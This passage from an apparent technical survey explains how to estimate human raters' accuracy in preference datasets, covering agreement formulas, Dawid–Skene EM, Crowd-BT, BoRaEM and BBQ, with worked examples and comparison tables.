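Suppose the true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. The products $b_1b_2$, $b_1b_3$ and $b_2b_3$ are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$. That makes $b_1 = 0.8$ and the first rater's accuracy 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 60% for the other two.

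Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that the raters' competence can be estimated from their votes only if at least three of them do better or worse than guessing. A third rater who guesses doesn't help, because that rater's advantage over guessing is zero, and so is its product with each of the other two raters' advantages.

With a limited number of pairs, a weak third rater is nearly as bad. In the example, 100 shared pairs would give each agreement rate a standard error of four or five percentage points. If raters 2 and 3 agreed on 61% of pairs instead of 56%, rater 1's estimated accuracy would fall to 80%. If they agreed on 51%, $b_1^2$ would come out at 3.84, which is impossible. Bonald and Combes show that the number of shared pairs needed for a given precision grows roughly with $1/(b_2 b_3)^2$. Estimating rater 1's accuracy with these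 two raters therefore takes about nine times as many pairs as with two 80% raters.

Preference datasets rarely have that much overlap. In MultiPref, two raters share only about 2.4 pairs on average. In HelpSteer3-Preference, most raters have no pair in common with most others. A developer therefore has to pool the labels and compare each rater with a consensus of the other raters.

If a dataset no longer records who gave which label, we can only estimate a common accuracy for all the raters. Setting $b_i = b_j$ gives the earlier calculation, in which 81% agreement implied 89% accuracy. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues) extends this to more than two possible labels, but has to assume that the developer knows how common each true label is, and that any labels raters confuse with each other are equally common. For preferences with ties, this would mean that a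 third of all pairs are true ties.

### Weighing the votes

Once a developer knows the raters' accuracies, majority voting is no longer the best way to combine their labels. Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy prefers answer A and two raters with 60% accuracy prefer answer B. If the two answers were equally likely to be better before the votes, the 90% rater's vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two votes each multiply the odds for B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or 2.25 together. The odds are then 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, for A, although B has the majority.

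Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which each rater has a weight of $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The weight is 2.2 for the 90% rater and 0.4 for each 60% rater, so it would take six 60% raters to outvote the 90% rater. The weight is zero at 50% and negative below that. Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer mistakes if errors are independent.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

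Good estimates of the right answers would make it easy to score the raters, and vice versa, so Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, alternate between estimating the answers and scoring the raters. They wrote for medicine, where several clinicians record facts about the same patient and nobody knows the true ones. Their method is an early use of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting a model's parameters to them. Huang and colleagues use Dawid and Skene's method to clean preference labels before fine-tuning.

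The hidden quantities are the true verdicts, and the parameters are the raters' confusion matrices $C^{(k)}$ and the share $\rho_t$ of pairs whose true verdict is $t$. Estimation commonly starts by treating the majority verdict on each pair as true.

The maximisation step scores the raters against the current verdicts. Let $\gamma_{it}$ be the current probability that the true verdict on pair $i$ is $t$. Then

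$$C^{(k)}_{tl} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{rater } k \text{ gave label } l \text{ on pair } i]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

where both sums run over the pairs that rater $k$ labelled. This is ordinary counting, except that a pair with an 80% chance of having A as the better answer counts as 0.8 of a pair for A and 0.2 for B. The new $\rho_t$ is the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all pairs.

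The expectation step then works out the verdicts again from the new scores:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\rho_t \prod_k C^{(k)}_{t,\, l_{ik}}}{\sum_{t'} \rho_{t'} \prod_k C^{(k)}_{t',\, l_{ik}}}$$

Here $l_{ik}$ is rater $k$'s label on pair $i$, and the product runs over the raters who labelled that pair. When there are two possible verdicts and each rater's error rate is the same for both, this reduces to the weighted vote. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

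The table shows the algorithm's progress on the three raters above, with one accuracy per rater and so many pairs that random variation doesn't affect the results. The last column gives the estimated probability that rater 1 is right when raters 2 and 3 both disagree with rater 1.

| Stage | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 1 right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority | 88.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 34% |
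| After 1 round | 86.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 42% |
| After 5 rounds | 86.6% | 82.7% | 60.3% | 47% |
| After 10 rounds | 87.2% | 82.2% | 60.2% | 49% |
| Limit | 90.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 60% |

Scoring raters against the majority overestimates the weakest rater's competence, because that rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Later rounds correct this, but it takes about twelve of them before the estimated odds favour rater 1 over the other two together. In their abstract, Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

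Each round of EM makes the observed labels more probable under the model or leaves their probability unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and which one it reaches depends on the starting point. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) therefore compute a starting point from the raters' labels. In their version with one accuracy per rater, they apply the agreement formula to each rater and the two other raters who agree or disagree most strongly with each other, then use the results as EM's starting values. They prove that with enough raters and items, a single round from this start recovers every true label with high probability. Full confusion matrices require more than pairwise agreement, so for these they split the raters into three groups and use statistics on how all three groups label the same item.

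### Guarantees and tests

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, give a guarantee for a different algorithm. It also alternates between answers and raters, but when it judges a rater on one item, it leaves out that rater's label on the item, so raters get no credit for agreeing with themselves. The result hardly depends on the starting point, because the algorithm in effect computes the leading eigenvector of a matrix. For large datasets with items assigned to raters at random, they prove that the labels needed per item grow in proportion to

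$$\frac{1}{\overline{b^2}} \log \frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the error rate the developer will accept and $\overline{b^2}$ is the average of $b^2$ over the raters. For the worst mix of raters, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The same analysis has a threshold below which scoring raters doesn't pay. With $m$ labels per item and $n$ labels per rater, the guarantee requires

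$$(m-1)(n-1)\left(\overline{b^2}\right)^2 > 1$$

Below the threshold, the error rate in their simulations rose with each round, and their algorithm did no better than majority voting. They report similar behaviour for EM. MultiPref, with 4 labels per pair and about 184 per rater, would be above the threshold if all its raters were more than about 60% accurate. HelpSteer3-Preference would need accuracy above about 65% to 70%, depending on how many labels each pair has. These figures are rough, since real assignments aren't random and the theory describes very large datasets.

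Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on five datasets with answer keys, which they used only to check the results. The table gives the share of items each method got wrong.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, started from the majority | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one text implies another | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 39.8% |
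| Dog breeds | 9 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 6 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 42.9% |
| Quality of documents | 5 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 52.0% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority voting on all five datasets, and starting it more carefully changed its error rate by at most about one percentage point. The method with the strongest guarantee did badly on four of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real data don't meet its assumptions, one of which is that raters find every item equally hard. None of the datasets contains preferences between answers to a chat question. The document-quality dataset is closest to such data in its number of labels per item, and Dawid–Skene removed only about a seventh of the errors there.

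Bonald and Combes report less encouraging results. On six datasets, some of which overlap with these, no method clearly beat majority voting except on bird species and search relevance. On the task of judging whether one text implies another, EM with the careful start was wrong on 16% of items after ten rounds, while majority voting was wrong on 10%. Zhang and colleagues ran EM until it converged and got an error rate of 7% on the same task. Stopping early may account for part of the difference, but a developer still can't assume that using estimated accuracies will beat a simple majority.

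### Telling good raters from bad ones

Agreement rates don't show which raters are right. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%. This is the same sign ambiguity as with deliberateness, so a developer again has to assume something about the raters as a group.

The usual assumption is that most raters beat chance. Bonald and Combes instead require the raters' average advantage to be positive. One rater with 95% accuracy and two with 40% have advantages of 0.9, −0.2 and −0.2, so the average is positive even though two of the three are worse than chance. Some software builds the usual assumption into its starting values. For example, the version of Dawid–Skene in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts each accuracy at a random number between 0.5 and 1.

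If the average advantage is close to zero, the sign is hard to find even with a lot of data. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 raters: two were 95% accurate, two were 5% accurate, and 46 were about 51% accurate. Each rater labelled roughly a quarter of 10,000 items. After ten rounds, EM with the careful start got 40% of items wrong, not much better than the 47% for majority vote. Their own method, which uses the agreement formula and infers every rater's sign from the rater whose sign is clearest, got 19% wrong. A developer who knew every rater's accuracy would have got 18% wrong.

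Karger and colleagues mention that the right answer can instead be defined as whatever most of the crowd would choose. The raters then beat chance on average by definition. But their accuracy now measures how typical their opinions are, so a specialist who sees an error that most people miss gets a low score.

### Raters with few labels

A rater whose true accuracy is 80% has a 33% chance of getting five out of five labels right. Even if the consensus labels are all correct, the rater's estimated accuracy is then 100% and the weight $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ is infinite. At 20 labels, which is near the lower figure for HelpSteer3-Preference, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is still nine percentage points. Bonald and Combes dropped every rater with fewer than ten labels because otherwise none of the methods consistently matched majority voting.

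Dropping raters discards their labels. An alternative is to start each rater with some imaginary labels, a simple form of Bayesian estimation. If everyone starts with ten imaginary labels, seven of them correct, a rater who then gets five out of five right scores 12/15, or 80%, while the score of a rater with hundreds of real labels hardly changes. The developer has to choose the imaginary labels, and that choice largely determines the scores when real labels are scarce. Imaginary labels are more necessary for estimating a confusion matrix than a single accuracy, because the matrix splits the same real labels across several numbers.

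### Pairs of unequal difficulty

Raters who work separately can still make correlated mistakes, because they all find the same pairs hard. Suppose three raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and half the pairs have a reward gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 3. Each rater is right 55% of the time on the close pairs and 95% on the clear ones, or 75% overall. Any two of them agree on about 50% of the close pairs and 91% of the clear ones, or 71% overall. With 71% agreement, the agreement formula gives an accuracy of 82%, which is higher than the true 75%.

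The estimates overstate all three raters' accuracy by the same amount here, so the raters' order doesn't change. But the algorithm will be too confident about close pairs, where each vote is less reliable than the estimated accuracy implies, and too cautious about clear ones.

GLAD, which models each rater's ability and each item's difficulty, is one remedy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives the probability of a correct label as the logistic function of the rater's ability times the item's easiness. For preferences, this is the deliberateness formula with the size of the reward gap as the easiness. However, GLAD has to estimate a separate easiness for every pair, and a preference dataset may have only three to five labels per pair.

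### Shared errors

Errors that raters share for other reasons do more damage. Suppose two raters always pick the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. A third rater is 90% accurate, and the third rater's mistakes have nothing to do with length. The first two agree on every pair, so their product is 1. Each agrees with the third on $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of pairs, which gives a product of 0.16. The formula then yields

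$$b_1^2 = \frac{1 \times 0.16}{0.16} = 1, \qquad b_3^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{1} = 0.0256$$

so it rates the first two at 100% and the third at 58%. A weighted vote with these scores always chooses the longer answer and is right 60% of the time, while the third rater alone would have been right 90% of the time. More pairs would only make the wrong scores more precise.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence between raters' errors the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, but people do share mistakes. Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because they often have to compare diagnostic tests without a perfect test to check them against. Torrance's thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994), examines how dependent errors affect the estimates.

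Shuffling the answers separately for each rater also keeps position bias from distorting the agreement formula's estimate. Suppose every rater is right 90% of the time when the better answer is on the left and 60% when it is on the right, for an average of 75%. If they all see a pair in the same order, two of them agree 67% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 79%. If the developer shuffles the order separately for each rater, agreement falls to 62.5% and the formula gives the correct 75%.

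Shuffling doesn't remove a shared taste for length, but adding a fourth rater can reveal it. If this rater is also careful, with 90% accuracy and errors independent of the first careful rater's, the two agree on 82% of pairs, a product of 0.64. Estimating the first careful rater's accuracy from the two length-lovers still gives 58%. Using the other careful rater and one length-lover instead gives $0.64 \times 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64$, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. If all the raters' errors were independent, every choice of partners would give the same result apart from sampling noise, so a large discrepancy is a sign that some raters share their mistakes.

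Bonald and Combes, like Zhang and colleagues, choose the partners with the strongest agreement to avoid dividing by a small number. This is sensible when errors are independent, but in this example it picks the two raters who favor length and gives the wrong score.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, use all the agreement rates at once. They compute a matrix of the covariances between every two raters' votes. If the raters' errors are independent, each off-diagonal entry is the product of one number for each of the two raters, up to a common factor, so these entries match those of a rank-one matrix. Each rater's number is proportional to their advantage over guessing and serves as their weight in the vote.

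Parisi and colleagues then add a group of raters, which they call a cartel, who all aim at some target other than the truth. They had deliberate conspirators in mind, but the same equations describe two raters who prefer longer answers, with the longer answer as the target. A cartel adds a second pattern to the table. They found that if the cartel is small enough, the strongest pattern still mostly reflects the honest raters, so the weighted vote is more robust than a plain majority, even though the developer doesn't know who belongs to the cartel. They expect each further independent cartel to add another pattern.

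This remedy depends on the careful raters being the stronger group. With two careful raters and two length-lovers, the agreement rates fit the true explanation and a false one equally well. In the false one, the length-lovers are always right, and the careful raters are 58% accurate and share their mistakes. A developer can tell which explanation is correct by using a few *test questions*, pairs in which the shorter answer is already known to be right. The careful raters will get about nine in ten of these right, and the length-lovers will get them all wrong.

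## Estimating competence and rewards together

Comparing raters' votes on the same pairs uses only part of the information in a preference dataset. If each item has a reward, a label on one pair also provides information about other pairs that contain either item. A developer can then compare raters who never judged the same pair, but has to estimate the rewards and the raters' competence at the same time.

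### How the reward scale links raters

Suppose raters compare three chat models, A, B and C, on many questions, and each model has a single reward. Rater 1 prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. If rater 1 has β = 1, both reward gaps are 1, so A is ahead of C by 2 and rater 1 would prefer A to C 88% of the time. Rater 2 compares only A with C and prefers A 73% of the time, so rater 2's β times the gap of 2 must equal 1, which makes β 0.5. The two raters have no pair in common, so the agreement formula could not have compared them.

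In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, Crowd-BT estimated the raters' weights well even with only one label per pair. The 100 simulated raters labelled 4,000 different pairs drawn from 100 items, and the estimated weights had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true weights. When 20 raters labelled each of 200 pairs instead, the correlation rose only slightly, to about 0.97.

The comparison between raters depends on the formula for their choices, because the prediction for A and C comes from adding two gaps. Suppose both raters reverse 20% of their verdicts and are otherwise identical, and the true gaps are 3 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 6 between A and C. Rater 1 prefers A to B and B to C 77% of the time, and rater 2 prefers A to C 80% of the time. The model with β predicts that a rater with rater 1's β would prefer A to C 92% of the time. It therefore assigns rater 2 a β only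 57% as large as rater 1's, although they differ only in that rater 2 judged a clearer pair.

### Fixing the scale

Setting rater 1's β to 1 was arbitrary, since the labels determine only the product of β and the reward gap. Rater 1's β is twice rater 2's on any scale, but the individual values depend on the scale chosen.

Shejole and colleagues scale the rewards to have a root mean square of 1, which makes β depend on the items. If a rater has β = 1 on some fixed scale, the same rater will have β = 2 in a dataset whose rewards have a root mean square of 2 on that scale, and β = 0.5 in a dataset of more similar items, whose rewards have a root mean square of 0.5. A developer therefore can't compare β between datasets unless some items or raters appear in both.

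Another convention sets the average β to 1. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) mention it in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* for the same model, which they use to rank, for example, delivery routes by difficulty. Under this convention, a rater's β depends on the other raters. If ten people who guess join ten equally careful raters with β = 1, the careful raters' β rises to 2 and all the rewards halve. Xie and colleagues treat the constraint as optional, which makes sense because they only use the order of the items, and the order doesn't depend on the scale.

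Once the rewards are normalised, Shejole and colleagues' upper limit of 1 on β is a restriction rather than a convention. Under that limit, no rater would pick the better of two items more than 88% of the time when the items' rewards differ by 2. However, the formula they use to update β doesn't enforce the limit.

Crowd-BT has no such free scale in principle, because the flip rate and the reward gap affect the curve differently. But the difference appears mainly on clear-cut pairs, so a dataset of close pairs leaves the scale almost as uncertain as if it were free.

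### Fitting Crowd-BT

Chen and colleagues look for the rewards and weights η that make the labels most probable. This search may have no solution. If an item has won all its comparisons, raising its reward always makes the labels more probable, so no finite reward is best. To prevent this, they add an imaginary item and two imaginary labels for each real item, as if a perfect rater had compared the two items twice and each had won once. A coefficient sets how much these imaginary labels count.

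The algorithm then alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, it improves the rewards using L-BFGS, a standard method that follows the gradient and approximates the curvature. With the rewards fixed, it improves each rater's weight using Newton's method, keeping the weight between 0 and 1. The weights are easier to optimize because, for fixed rewards, each rater's log-likelihood has a single peak. The rewards can have several local optima once raters have weights below 1, so the result can depend on the starting point.

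Chen and colleagues recommend starting every rater at η = 1, which makes the first reward step an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If most raters are bad, they recommend starting each rater's weight at their score on a few test questions. They compared the two starts on simulated data with 100 items and 4,000 labels. In the table, accuracy is the share of item pairs that the estimated rewards order correctly.

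| Average true weight of the raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all raters start at 1 | Crowd-BT, started from five test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

Reversing the ranking that scored 10.9% would give 89.1%, so Crowd-BT had found nearly the right order, but in reverse. Crowd-BT has the same sign ambiguity as the model with β, and starting it at η = 1 leads to the solution in which most raters are honest. Five test questions per rater were enough to lead it to the other solution.

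Shejole and colleagues criticise Crowd-BT for requiring test questions, but Chen and colleagues call for them only when most raters are bad. As a substitute, Shejole and colleagues propose treating a pair as a test question if more than ten raters judged it and at least 90% agreed. This wouldn't help if most raters are malicious, because the agreed answer will usually be wrong.

They also tested Crowd-BT on real judgments of which of two passages is harder to read, with 624 raters who gave about 20 labels each. It ordered 69.8% of passage pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. Reducing the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting lowered accuracy to 66.9%. Crowd-BT estimated that about half the raters were perfect. Some of them may have been, but with 20 labels the estimate for a merely good rater can easily reach the upper limit of 1.

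### BoRaEM

*BoRaEM*, the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, fits the model with β, which is a more regular problem than fitting Crowd-BT. With β fixed, finding the rewards is a logistic regression, whose likelihood has a single peak, and the same is true of finding β with the rewards fixed. Searching for both at once is harder because the model multiplies them together. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so each of the two steps would normally need its own iterative search. BoRaEM avoids this with a technique called Pólya-Gamma augmentation.

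For label $i$ by rater $k$, let $d_i$ be the current reward of the item the rater preferred minus that of the other item, and let $\psi_i = \beta_k d_i$. The label's probability is $\sigma(\psi_i)$, which can be rewritten as

$$\sigma(\psi_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\psi_i/2} \int_0^\infty e^{-\omega_i \psi_i^2/2}\, p(\omega_i)\, d\omega_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is a hidden positive number with a Pólya-Gamma distribution, whose density is $p$. It is there to simplify the calculation and doesn't describe the rater or the items. For a known $\omega_i$, the logarithm of the expression is $\psi_i/2 - \omega_i\psi_i^2/2$ plus a constant. This is a parabola in $\psi_i$, and a sum of parabolas is easy to maximise.

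The expectation step replaces each hidden number with its average, given the current rewards and β values:

$$\bar\omega_i = \frac{\tanh(\psi_i/2)}{2\psi_i}$$

The average depends only on $|\psi_i|$. It falls from 1/4 at $|\psi_i| = 0$ to 0.231 at $|\psi_i| = 1$ and 0.083 at $|\psi_i| = 6$.

The maximisation step is then a weighted least-squares problem that fits the rewards and β values. Each label has a target of $1/(2\bar\omega_i)$ for $\psi_i$ and a weight of $\bar\omega_i$. The target is 2 when the current $\psi_i$ is 0, and slightly more than 6 when it is 6 or −6.

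With the rewards fixed, the best β for rater $k$ is

$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \bar\omega_i d_i^2}$$

where both sums run over that rater's labels. Suppose a rater judged four pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picked the better item in three of them. The differences $d_i$ are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 2. Starting from β = 1, every $\bar\omega_i$ is 0.231, so the new β is $2/(2 \times 4 \times 0.231) = 1.08$. Putting 1.08 back into the expectation step gives 1.10 in the next round, and the estimate settles at ln 3 = 1.10. This is the β for which the logistic formula gives 75% at a gap of 1, so the algorithm has matched the rater's actual record.

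With β fixed, the best reward for item $j$ is a weighted average over all the comparisons it appeared in:

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i \beta_{k(i)}^2\, \bar\omega_i \left( r_{o(i)} \pm \dfrac{1}{2\beta_{k(i)}\bar\omega_i} \right)}{\sum_i \beta_{k(i)}^2\, \bar\omega_i}$$

Here $k(i)$ is the rater, $o(i)$ is the other item in the comparison, and the sign is plus if item $j$ won and minus if it lost. Each win suggests that the item's reward exceeds its opponent's by some amount. For a close pair, that amount is about 2 if the rater has β = 1 and about 4 if the rater has β = 0.5, but the second estimate gets only a quarter of the weight. Multiplying out the brackets shows that a guesser's labels have no effect and that a win awarded by an adversary counts as a loss.

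Each item's reward depends on its opponents' rewards, so BoRaEM solves the equations for all items at once as a linear system. It alternates between updating β and the rewards several times, then rescales them and returns to the expectation step. It stops when the average log-likelihood per label improves by less than one millionth.

The BoRaEM software starts every rater at β = 0.8 and every reward at zero. The published pseudocode updates β first, but with these starting values that would set every β to zero and keep it there, so an implementation has to update the rewards first. The software also puts a normal prior on β, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which adds 1 to the sum $\sum_i \bar\omega_i d_i^2$ in the formula for β. This pulls the estimates toward zero, so raters with few labels are rated closer to guessing than they would be by the formula alone. If the rewards stay fixed,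 the rater with four labels gets a β of about 0.5 instead of 1.10. With 40 labels in the same proportions, the estimate is 0.97.

### What BoRaEM's theorem guarantees

When estimation alternates between β and the rewards, the maximisation step could get stuck at a poor local optimum. Shejole and colleagues give a theorem that addresses this risk. They arrange the products of β and reward in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards, so the table has rank one, and each label depends on the difference between two entries in one row. They can therefore use known results on recovering a low-rank table from a limited number of measurements.

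For each maximisation step, the theorem bounds how far any local optimum can be from the best rank-one approximation to a table that meets every label's target exactly. The bound is looser when the approximation fits the table less well. It doesn't involve the true rewards, so a developer could solve every step almost perfectly and still end up with the wrong ranking.

The theorem also requires all rewards to lie within 0.1 of zero. Two rewards can then differ by at most 0.2, so even an ideal rater with β = 1 would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. BoRaEM's normalisation breaks this condition, because rewards with a root mean square of 1 can't all be that small. Shrinking the rewards and raising β to compensate doesn't solve this, because the theorem limits β to 1.

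Two further conditions seem to contradict each other. The first is that the number of labels must exceed the number of raters times the number of items, multiplied by a factor that the proof makes very large. On FaceAge, one of the paper's own datasets, raters times items is about 150 times the number of labels even without that factor. The second is that no rater's comparisons form a loop. A rater who compares A with B, B with C and A with C breaks this condition even if the verdicts are consistent, because targets of about 2 for the first two comparisons put A about 4 above C, while the target for the third is also about 2. Without loops, the number of pairs a rater compares must be less than the number of items. The total number of labels is then always below raters times items, so no dataset seems able to satisfy both conditions.

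That leaves only EM's usual guarantee that no round makes the labels less probable, which doesn't rule out a poor final solution.

### Results on faces and reading passages

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 raters gave 250,249 labels on which of two people looked older, and the true order comes from the people's ages. The dataset's creators had already removed spammers, whom they identified using pairs with a large age difference. Passage is a version of the reading-difficulty data, with 11,763 labels from 624 raters. The table gives the share of item pairs ordered correctly and the running time.

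| Method | FaceAge | Passage | Time on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% | 51 s |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17% | 69.30% | 41 s |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

On FaceAge, estimating the raters' competence gains at most 0.2 percentage points. With the worst raters removed and about 55 comparisons per face, plain Bradley–Terry already averages out most random mistakes. Many of the remaining errors probably come from comparing people of similar age, or from nearly all raters misjudging the same face as older or younger than it is, which weighting the raters differently can't correct.

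The gain on Passage is larger, at 1.6 points for BoRaEM and 2.0 for Crowd-BT. Chen and colleagues also found that Crowd-BT did better on this data than a model with a noise level for each rater, which got 68.6%. Some raters may have made occasional mistakes on obvious pairs, which suits Crowd-BT's formula, but its 0.4-point lead over BoRaEM on one small dataset is weak evidence of such mistakes.

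The heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model uses the same formula as BoRaEM but fits it by gradient descent. Their results differ by 0.01 points on FaceAge and 0.06 on Passage, so the benefit of BoRaEM's Pólya-Gamma augmentation is speed. BoRaEM was about 13 times as fast on FaceAge and 9 times as fast on Passage.

### Spammers and scarce labels

Competence matters more when there are more bad raters. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to both datasets until they made up 44.4% of all raters, and gave each one about as many comparisons as a real rater. One test used spammers who chose at random, another used spammers who always favoured one side of the screen, and a third used spammers who deliberately picked the wrong item. A fourth test mixed all three types in equal numbers.

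On FaceAge, BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous models stayed the most accurate throughout, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Plain Bradley–Terry and BARP got much worse, which is expected for BARP because it can't represent a rater who guesses. Dishonest raters never outnumbered honest ones in these tests. If they did, the sign of the rewards would be in doubt.

The sign is already in doubt in the paper's fully simulated data, where β is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average rater is slightly adversarial in about half of the random draws. In those draws, an algorithm that starts every rater at 0.8 should reverse the ranking, as Crowd-BT did for Chen and colleagues. But Shejole and colleagues report consistently high accuracy for the methods that estimate competence. They also report that starting from −β gives the same accuracy as starting from β, although the symmetry they cite would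 reverse the ranking. They presumably correct the sign when they measure accuracy, using the true rewards, which a developer doesn't have.

Estimating competence can also make the reward estimates less accurate. In other simulations, Shejole and colleagues removed the adversaries by drawing β between 0 and 1. With 500 raters and 100 items, they varied the number of labels from 2,000 to 100,000, or from 4 to 200 per rater. With the fewest labels, plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model, because a few labels are not enough to estimate a rater's β accurately, and the errors in β carry over to the rewards. With more labels per rater, the order reversed. Scarce labels reduced Crowd-BT's accuracy more than BoRaEM's, and Crowd-BT remained less accurate up to about 20 labels per rater, which is not far below the number in HelpSteer3-Preference.

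Xie and colleagues prove that modelling differences between raters gives strictly more precise reward estimates if the raters do differ. This is consistent with the simulations because the proof assumes that the formula with β is correct and that the number of labels grows while the number of raters stays fixed, so every rater eventually supplies plenty of labels. Developers more often grow a dataset by hiring more raters, and then the number of labels per rater may never rise.

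### BBQ

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, designed *BBQ* (Bayesian Bradley–Terry with rater quality) to rank generative models from people's votes. Its assumptions about unknown raters are more favourable. It assumes that rater $k$ follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q_k$ and otherwise picks either option with equal probability. This is Crowd-BT with $q = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, except that $q$ can't be negative, so BBQ can ignore a malicious rater but can't learn from one.

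The hidden quantity in BBQ's version of EM is whether each label was a judgment or a coin toss. The expectation step computes the probability $u_i$ that label $i$ was a judgment:

$$u_i = \frac{q_k\, \sigma(d_i)}{q_k\, \sigma(d_i) + (1 - q_k)/2}$$

When a rater with $q = 0.8$ compares two items with a gap of 3, a label favoring the better item has an 88% probability of being a judgment. For a label favoring the worse item, the probability is 27%, and it falls to 2% at a gap of 6. A careless click on the worse item in an obvious pair therefore has almost no effect on the rewards, whichever rater made it. In BoRaEM, the same label has nearly its full effect on the rewards unless the rater has a low β.

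The maximisation step then counts judgments. With the default settings, the new estimate of a rater's quality is

$$q_k = \frac{\sum_i u_i + 9}{n_k + 10}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of labels from that rater. Every rater thus starts with ten imaginary labels, nine of them proper judgments. Suppose a rater labels 20 pairs with a gap of 3 and gets ten right, which is what guessing would produce. BBQ's estimate settles at a $q$ of about 0.58, so it still treats more than half of this rater's labels as judgments. BoRaEM would set β to zero straight away, because the ten positive differences cancel the ten negative ones. On the other hand, BBQ gives a careful newcomer more credit than BoRaEM does.

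For the rewards, BBQ imagines each comparison as a race in which an item with a higher reward tends to arrive sooner. If the arrival times follow exponential distributions, the chance of arriving first is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Treating the arrival times as hidden quantities too gives an update without any gradient search:

$$e^{r_j} \leftarrow \frac{W_j + 4}{\sum_i u_i / \left(e^{r_j} + e^{r_{o(i)}}\right) + 0.1}$$

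$W_j$ is the sum of $u_i$ over the comparisons that item $j$ won, and the sum below runs over all its comparisons. The numbers 4 and 0.1 come from a prior distribution and keep the rewards finite, much like the imaginary item in Crowd-BT.

Aczel and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for BBQ as for BoRaEM, but for the probability of the parameters given the labels. Jin and colleagues had already given a convergence guarantee for gradient descent on the model with β, although Aczel and colleagues argue that earlier methods that model rater quality lacked such guarantees.

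BBQ was tested by repeatedly drawing random samples of raters and checking how often the top item matched the top item in a reference ranking from the full data. This measures stability rather than correctness, because none of the datasets has a true ranking. A method that makes the same mistake every time would score 100%. The table gives the results on six of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Bayesian Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
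|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (language models) | 1,977 | 53 | 97.3% | 85.6% | 97.5% |
| MT-bench (language models) | 65 | 52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConHa (image compression) | 40 | 38 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| IHQ, screened raters (image compression) | 50 | 40 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| IHQ, unscreened raters | 62 | 33 | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| IHQ, all raters | 112 | 36 | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

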